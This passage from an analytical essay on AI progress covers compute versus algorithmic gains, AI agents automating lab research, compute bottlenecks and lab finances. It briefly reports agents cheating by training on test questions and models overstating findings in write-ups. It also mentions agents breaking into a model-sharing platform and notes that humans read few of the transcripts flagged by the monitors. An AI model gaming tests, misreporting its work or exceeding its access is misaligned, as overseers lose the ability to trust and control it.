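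The researchers did find a "secret sauce" that let some companies use compute more efficiently than others. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft 60 times. Microsoft's figure is probably so high largely because of its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by larger models. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, so a company that makes one very efficient model evidently can't always make another. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

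These differences mattered much less at the frontier. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and calculate that the growth in compute was enough to account for the whole improvement between them. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and got its score through size.

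Compute mattered less for matching an old result. In early 2023 a major developer needed about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 15% on the exam, after an adjustment for guessing. That later fell to 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold drop. Including small developers, the drop is nearly 8,000-fold. Even spread over the full 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, these drops amount to yearly gains of about 6-fold and 60-fold. The higher rate matches the top of Scher's range.

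The result for frontier models depends on figures that OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues put the growth in the top models' compute at nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so if they measured from that model, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. In 2025 OpenAI could not easily spare the hardware for a run a quarter that size, so that estimate is probably too high. A 500-fold increase seems more plausible. Alongside the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, it would still account for about three quarters of the improvement.

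A more important limit is that the best model in the data does not reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about the gains from RL. It also relies mainly on one exam, although a repeat with hard mathematics problems gave similar results, with compute explaining about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

### Methods that work better with more compute

Dividing the credit between compute and better methods is straightforward only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together they made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements must partly overlap.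 Published estimates for mixture of experts, better training text and better tokenizers would bring the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, an effect that can mislead a lab testing ideas on small models. They extrapolated both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of 2023, and added the gain from dividing compute as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

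| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is 2.1-fold a year. This is still 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate, and better data or many small improvements could explain the rest. At 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would have brought in ten years, so a university group with a small budget saw far less progress than a large lab.

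When a method helps more at larger scale, the split between compute and methods is partly arbitrary. Suppose a new method makes compute 6 times as effective in a small run and 28 times as effective in a run a hundred times larger, roughly as the Transformer did. A lab that moves from the small run to the large one and adopts the method raises its effective compute 2,800-fold, and it ends up with the same model whichever change it makes first. If it changes the method first, the method contributes a factor of 6 and compute contributes a factor of 467, or 77% of the gain on a log scale. If it adds the compute first, compute contributes a factor of 100, or 58% of the gain.

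The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, with no new inventions along the way. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as the runs get bigger. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. A lab could therefore report fast algorithmic progress against an old baseline while making none against its latest model.

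The general point is sound, but the exact shares are uncertain. The forecast at 10^22 FLOP extrapolates very far from such small models, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it a lot. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before large-scale RL, and includes no experiments on training text, which would be a serious omission if *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is right.

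*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods have favoured large runs but offers another explanation. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would suit bigger runs. With a fixed amount of hardware, researchers might have found more improvements that don't need bigger runs. If so, future methods will depend less on growing compute than the historical record suggests.

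### What Anthropic disclosed

In a statement on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. McCandlish made the same case that day, disclosing that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He said that some took much less and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

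*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that the figure includes RL, so Anthropic did not simply move a large amount of compute from pretraining to a later stage. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and these may include the models that matter most for the argument. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.

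An upper limit on compute also doesn't show how fast compute grew. A lab could go from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a ninefold increase, and stay under the limit. To show how much methods contributed, Anthropic would have to publish each model's compute alongside its score. Kaplan has presumably seen those numbers, so his judgement is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

If Kaplan is right that outsiders overestimate training compute, studies that rely on their estimates attribute too much of the improvement to compute. Suppose researchers believe that a lab's compute grew 16-fold in two years and its efficiency grew 36-fold, or sixfold a year, so effective compute grew 576-fold. If the latest model actually used a third of the compute they assumed, compute grew only 5.3-fold, and efficiency must have grown 108-fold, or more than tenfold a year, to give the same total. Compute's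 share of the improvement, on a log scale, drops from 44% to 26%.

This may partly explain why Mertens and colleagues disagree with Kaplan, since they had to estimate the compute of most closed models. Timing may explain the rest, as their data end in March 2025, just after GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI relied on a much larger training run. Labs got many of the later gains from RL and from better base models of moderate size. The pattern at Anthropic also may not hold at other labs, because Anthropic is unusually efficient by its own account.

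Rapid progress in methods weakens rules that depend on the size of a training run. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, or about 4 × 10^23 at the lower of Scher's estimated catch-up rates. BackslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would therefore fail sooner than their designers expect. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI speeds up research, as well as compute. According to IT之家, he noted that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had excluded the Hugging Face incident from the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

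### Compute as a source of better methods

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with his view that methods have mattered most, because finding better methods takes experiments that need compute, so better methods are partly a return on compute.

Suppose a lab doubles its training compute in a year and makes its methods ten times as efficient, a gain that Davidson has heard rumours of. Better methods then account for 77% of the growth in effective compute, and the larger training run accounts for 23%. But better methods also depend partly on compute. The formula that Tadepalli uses gives R&D compute a weight of 0.45 in the search for better methods and gives labour the rest. If R&D compute and labour grew at the same rate, compute accounts for 45% of the methods' contribution, or another 35 percentage points, which brings its total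 share to 58%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat compute as the only input that limits progress. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

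growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates here are measured on a log scale. If experimental compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency. If training compute also grows half as fast, then so do effective compute and the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share methods but differ in compute. The theory requires the logarithm of the time horizon to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they allowed for Meta having trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which made the larger models less efficient. From the same analysis, they estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and the line levelled off somewhat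 at the top. It also doesn't show whether experiments or researchers produce better methods, because it tests only the link between compute and performance.

The share of improvement that comes from compute matters most when compute growth slows. Suppose a lab's training and experimental compute had each been growing fourfold a year and its efficiency 3.5-fold, so that its effective compute grew 14-fold a year. Compute growth then drops to twofold a year, which is half the former rate on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how long the lab would need for the next 14-fold gain in effective compute.

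| What drives better methods | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Time for a 14-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input: methods improve at a fixed rate | 3.5 times | 7 times | 16 months |
| Labour and compute, with Tadepalli's weights | 2.6 times | 5.3 times | 19 months |
| Experimental compute alone | 1.9 times | 3.7 times | 24 months |

The middle row assumes that labour had been growing as fast as compute and continues to do so. The number of human staff normally grows more slowly, so compute would have contributed more to past progress than the row implies, and the true delay would be longer. Forecasts that treat algorithmic progress as a fixed yearly gain will underestimate the delay from a chip shortage.

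Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If compute kept growing at its old pace, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them comes after growth slows.

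These dates are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and newer models have improved faster than that. The length of the delays depends on the assumption that compute alone limits research. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out an acceleration driven by software on fixed hardware. Past trends can't confirm it, because a lab that doubles its compute usually hires more researchers too. If AI systems could supply much more research labour while compute growth slows, the delays would be shorter.

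*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed number of people. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other factor. Labs could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the results of each year's scaling ladder, which would allow better measurements of efficiency.

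## AI models doing the lab's own research

Each model now helps build its successor. A researcher describes an experiment, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) write the code, start the training runs, fix crashes and summarise the results. The agents also suggest what to try next. Successful changes go into the next model, which can then do more of this research.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. OpenAI is working towards it. Pachocki calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but is prioritising the automation of its own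 research.

### Code, productivity and progress

Reports about this feedback often mix up the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of researchers, and the speed at which models improve. AI can write 100% of the code while models improve no faster than before.

Imagine a lab with ten researchers who each work 160 hours a month. An experiment takes a researcher six hours to code and ten hours to plan and interpret, so each researcher completes ten a month. The lab's chips can run 100 experiments a month, which is just enough. One experiment in 20 produces an improvement worth keeping. Then AI takes over all the coding:

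| | People write the code | AI writes the code, same chips | AI writes the code, plenty of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Experiments each researcher has time for | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Experiments the lab completes | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Improvements found | 5 | 5 | 8 |

With the same number of chips, the researchers have time for 60% more experiments but can't run them all. They could drop the least promising ones, which would help a little. With plenty of chips, the lab finds eight improvements instead of five, and is then limited by the ten hours of human judgement each experiment needs. Models would still improve less than 60% faster, because part of their progress comes from larger training runs. If larger runs account for half of the progress and their contribution stays the same, the overall speed-up is 30%.

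### What the labs disclose

Figures about code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In accounts of Anthropic's June report, Claude's share of the company's code is either 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or more than 90% (The Decoder). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code as before. The Decoder considers the real gain in productivity unclear. When code takes almost no effort to write, engineers may produce longer programs and tools they would once have done without.

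OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's agents now run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Until June they ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Running time is only a rough measure of labour, since an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails.

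OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August it included much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but still very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This drop is better evidence of time saved than the amount of code, because waiting for help directly delays experiments.

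OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Agents' success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures leave out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

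The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown a lot, so the extra compute may have contributed as much to the record as the agents did. The company expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

Anthropic tries to measure how much of the work AI leads, using a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI needs no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

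To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so a bias shared by the two models could affect the result. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish the measure regularly, which should show whether the rise continues.

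Automating the work also means automating much of its supervision. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but people read only about 50 of them.

Google DeepMind's October safety report for its newest model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although parts of the work are becoming automated. The main evidence, according to the news site Decrypt, is that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon itself scored above that trend, which Google credited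 to more compute and organisational investment.

On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a much weaker meaning than an AI that works alone. Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and the steady trend would then hide a large contribution. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google.

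Even with inside access, researchers at METR and Anthropic remain very uncertain how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI assistance and how much from extra compute, according to METR. It says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations.

### Tests outside the labs

Agents do best at research tasks that come with clear instructions. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later.

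AI models are also becoming good at deciding which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the results did not depend on how well each model could program. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

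Comparing a model with the best human attempt is a demanding test, but there were only eight tasks, and recruited experts don't know a lab's models as well as its own staff do. An internal test at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions held up against a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison would favour Claude if Anthropic often picked points where the researcher had chosen poorly.

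In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

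*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could produce a whole piece of research. Some earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but reviewers' decisions vary a lot, and an accepted paper does not show how many others failed. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave well-resourced agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. They might have favoured their own approach, though their knowledge of the problems also made them unusually well placed to spot a mistake. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

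In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes an earlier test in which agents had to turn base models into useful assistants. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the versions made by the developers' own teams scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap between them. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. A lab that automates this kind of work still has to check that its improvements are real, which takes human time unless another model can do it reliably.

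In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Simple or moderately difficult ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, together made training about 21 times faster, which is nearly nine tenths of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

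Four of the records credit AI agents, each alongside a person. METR classed none of the four as a deep idea, but many recent human records were just as modest. One agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. The records show that agents can contribute, but not how productive they are, because nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed.

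These tests suggest that agents can speed up research when people set the goals, but that in mid-2026 they were still poor at finding a new direction. TasteVal's doubling time is a reason to expect such results to go out of date quickly.

### Does limited compute cap the feedback?

A lab can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, but each copy needs chips for its experiments. Much of the practical dispute about whether automation will accelerate AI research concerns how well extra ideas and better choices can make up for a shortage of chips. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split between observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration and others who expect a mundane extension of existing software tools.

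The argument for a cap on automated research is that useful tests may need a lot of compute. Suppose a lab has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments. It can run 10,000 tests of 10^23 FLOP each, but only 100 tests of 10^25. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones. If promising ideas therefore need tests close to full scale, the lab can check only about 100 ideas a year, and a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

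Better training methods can reduce the compute a test needs. If efficiency triples, the lab can use the same compute to train 300 test models as good as its old 100. This helps a researcher who wants to know how an idea works in a model of a certain ability. But suppose the researcher wants to know whether the idea will work in the lab's next big run, and the test has to use a tenth of that run's compute. If the run still uses 10^26 FLOP, the test still needs 10^25 FLOP, even though the efficiency gain makes both models better.

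Another reply is that AI could choose better tests. If a lab chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the figure from TasteVal, its 100 large tests would yield as much as 230 do now. The gain is limited, because even a perfect chooser would have to run the tests that succeed. If five in every 100 tested ideas now succeed, a perfect chooser would find five successes in five tests, a 20-fold gain. A lab that achieved this would still progress much faster on the same chips.

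The best public evidence that chips are scarce comes from an interruption at OpenAI. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to RL work on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the RL chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

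OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If ideas had been the main shortage, many of the chips would have stayed idle. But the substitute experiments may have been less valuable, and the data cover only one week and one kind of work. Google's explanation for Argon's high score also suggests that compute limits progress, though Google named organisational investment too. Human judgement appears to be another limit, since 88% of the code changes needed a person.

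The NanoGPT contest offers some evidence against the need for full-scale tests. A complete run now takes eight chips less than a minute and a half, so almost any lab could try thousands of ideas. Muon, a training method invented in the contest, has since helped to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A small test can thus find an idea that works at scale, although somebody still had to try Muon on a large model to check that it didn't help only small ones. Epoch AI's experiment is evidence of a different bottleneck. Its two models had money for experiments and still produced little, so they mainly lacked good ideas.

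The dispute can be put into a formula that economists often use for two inputs that partly replace each other:

speed of progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, including the work of AI agents, and C is R&D compute, both measured relative to today. The number ρ describes how easily labour can stand in for compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Tadepalli's, L^0.55 × C^0.45, in which more labour always helps. If ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling, however many agents the lab adds. With compute fixed at today's level, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

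| Ease of replacing compute with labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (ρ = −1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Easier (ρ = −0.2) | 3.1 | 7.5 | 54 |
| Tadepalli's formula (ρ near 0) | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |

Nobody currently measures the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish these cases. If agents were as productive per hour as humans, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days per human day would have multiplied its research labour by 4.1. With compute fixed, that would make progress 1.7 times as fast if compute is hard to replace and 2.2 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula. Agents are probably less productive than that, which would bring the two predictions closer together, and compute has not stayed fixed.

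A lab could test directly whether compute limits its research. It could randomly give some teams twice the chips and others twice the budget for agents, then compare after several months how much training compute each group's accepted improvements saved. If extra chips led to many more improvements but extra agents led to almost none, compute would already be the limit. If both helped, the lab could still speed up its research with more agents and the chips it has.

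## Paying for the next cycle and finding the hardware

A lab pays to develop a model before customers pay to use it, and while it sells that model it is already paying for a more expensive one. Dario Amodei described the effect on a company's accounts in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, which he stressed used invented numbers, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the lab also spends $10 billion on the model's successor, so the company loses $7 billion for the year.

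### Three generations of models

The table uses Amodei's ratios, but each new model costs five times as much as the last until the fourth year, when the company stops increasing its development budget. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Income from the current model | Cost of running it | Cost of developing the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
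| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 | −10 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 25 | +50 |

The first three models make profits of $2 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion over their lives, but the company loses more money each year until the fourth. If it had spent $125 billion on the next model that year, it would have lost $50 billion. After running costs, each of these models earns three times what it cost to develop, so the company breaks even in a year when the next model costs three times as much as the last.

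The profits depend on how long a model sells and how much better it is than its predecessor. The next table varies both for the third model, which cost $25 billion to develop.

| Third model | Income | Running cost | Profit after development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for 12 months | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Sells for 6 months | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Sells for 4 months | 33.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Sells for 3 months | 25 | 6.3 | −6.3 |
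| Sells for 12 months, but customers pay no more in total than for the second model | 20 | 5 | −10 |

In the last row, one disappointing model wipes out everything the second model earned. Amodei allowed for this in an earlier version of his example, which *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes. He said the cycle could end with models reaching the largest practical size, leaving a big and very profitable business, or with models no longer improving, in which case companies would lose what they had spent on the last generation.

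Patel objected that a lab can't choose to stop developing new models. If it did, it would make money for perhaps two months before its customers left for a competitor's model. On that view, developing the next model is an ordinary cost of staying in business, and leaving it out makes the company look more profitable than it is. Amodei replied that growth in development budgets will eventually slow, because they can't grow faster than the economy for long. This answers part of the objection, since the company in the first table does make money in its fourth year while still paying for a new model. But that requires customers to keep paying for improvements that come from a budget of constant size.

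### What the companies' accounts show

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of Epoch AI, was the first real test of Amodei's claim, and its results counted against it. The paper estimated the income and costs of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish income by model, so the estimate covers all its products over those four months. Income was about $6 billion, and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion.

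OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. Even ignoring staff and marketing costs, GPT-5 earned back only 40% of that. At the same rate, it would have needed ten months in total to earn back the full amount, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. The $5 billion is a rough measure of GPT-5's cost, because some of that research helped later models and some of GPT-5's development took place earlier.

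OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a much bigger gap. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, from a financial statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 look much better. The company applied in October to list its shares, which required it to publish detailed figures. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, minus the second quarter. The third-quarter figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

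| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out shares given to staff and non-cash donations. These donations came to $2 billion in the third quarter, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit. The company mainly blames the loss on compute it had to rent at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts.

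These figures support Amodei's account better than GPT-5 does. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in those months, and Epoch AI put its R&D compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion. Half a year of sales therefore more than covered the combined $13 billion, which paid for developing and running the models on sale and for much of the compute for their successors. Salaries would reduce the surplus considerably. Compute spending also fell relative to revenue only recently, from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*.

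Anthropic's filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had issued the notes to raise money, and they became more valuable as the company did, which accounting rules treat as a loss. The net loss is therefore weak evidence about whether models are profitable. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. However, $111 billion of the total raised arrived in the first half of 2026, so the large balance partly reflects how recently the money came in.

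SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported its first profit as a public company in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, attributes the profit to its AI business. This is weak evidence that training models is profitable, because Anthropic rents xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, puts that contract at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX may be earning more from renting data centres to a competitor than from its own models.

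In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of the two largest sellers at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue in its accounts. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion by the end of March, but its actual revenue over the preceding three months was only $4.7 billion.

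Anthropic's revenue ran at an annual rate of $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third. If Anthropic's annual rate in July lay between those figures, OpenAI's was between $32 billion and $54 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was therefore probably still spending about as much on compute as it earned, not counting salaries.

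### How long a model keeps earning

Competition from better models is the most visible thing that shortens a model's life. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions restrictions on Fable related to data retention and a possible summer lull, so competition may not explain all of the slowdown.

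Cheaper models that trail the leaders take the customers who don't need the best model. DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.4 Pro by eight points on the ECI, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. The gap can be smaller on particular tasks. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that the Chinese model Qwen 3.5-35B, which anyone can download, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks at $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $3.00. Selected benchmarks tend to make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is, but a customer whose work resembles those tests could save 97% on input tokens.

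Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving every three and a quarter months. Suppose the price of the third model in the worked example fell at that rate for a year, its running costs fell just as fast, and customers used it no more than before. Its average price over the year would be 36% of the starting price, so it would bring in $36 billion. After $9 billion in running costs and $25 billion in development costs, its profit would be $2 billion instead of $50 billion.

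The usual reply is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points out that the cost of AI can keep falling, but customers' total spending has to rise for investors to get their money back. If every customer kept buying the same level of performance as its price fell 13-fold, a lab would need 52 times as much use to quadruple its revenue.

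Many customers move to the newest model instead and keep paying a high price. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (5% of second-quarter revenue). If prices had fallen at Epoch AI's rate, it would have lost nearly half of its second-quarter revenue, or about $5.5 billion. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. This is good evidence that demand can outgrow price cuts, but it covers only one quarter, and customers may have used Claude more because it had improved rather than because it was cheaper.

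Greater use also has to be profitable. OpenAI's cost of serving users roughly quadrupled in 2025, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after those costs) fell from 40% to 33%. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that 40% to 50% of the compute used to serve users went to free users. These users may later subscribe or see advertisements, which OpenAI has begun to show, but until then a cheaper and more popular product can increase OpenAI's losses.

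Amodei expects three or four labs to keep reasonable profit margins, as the big cloud companies do, because entering the market costs so much and the models have different strengths. High entry costs protect last year's best model less than the current one, because at the catch-up rates Scher estimated, a follower can match last year's model with a small fraction of the compute. Amodei makes an exception for the case where AI systems learn to build models without much help, since the expertise that now keeps competitors out would then be available to everyone.

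### Buying compute before the customers arrive

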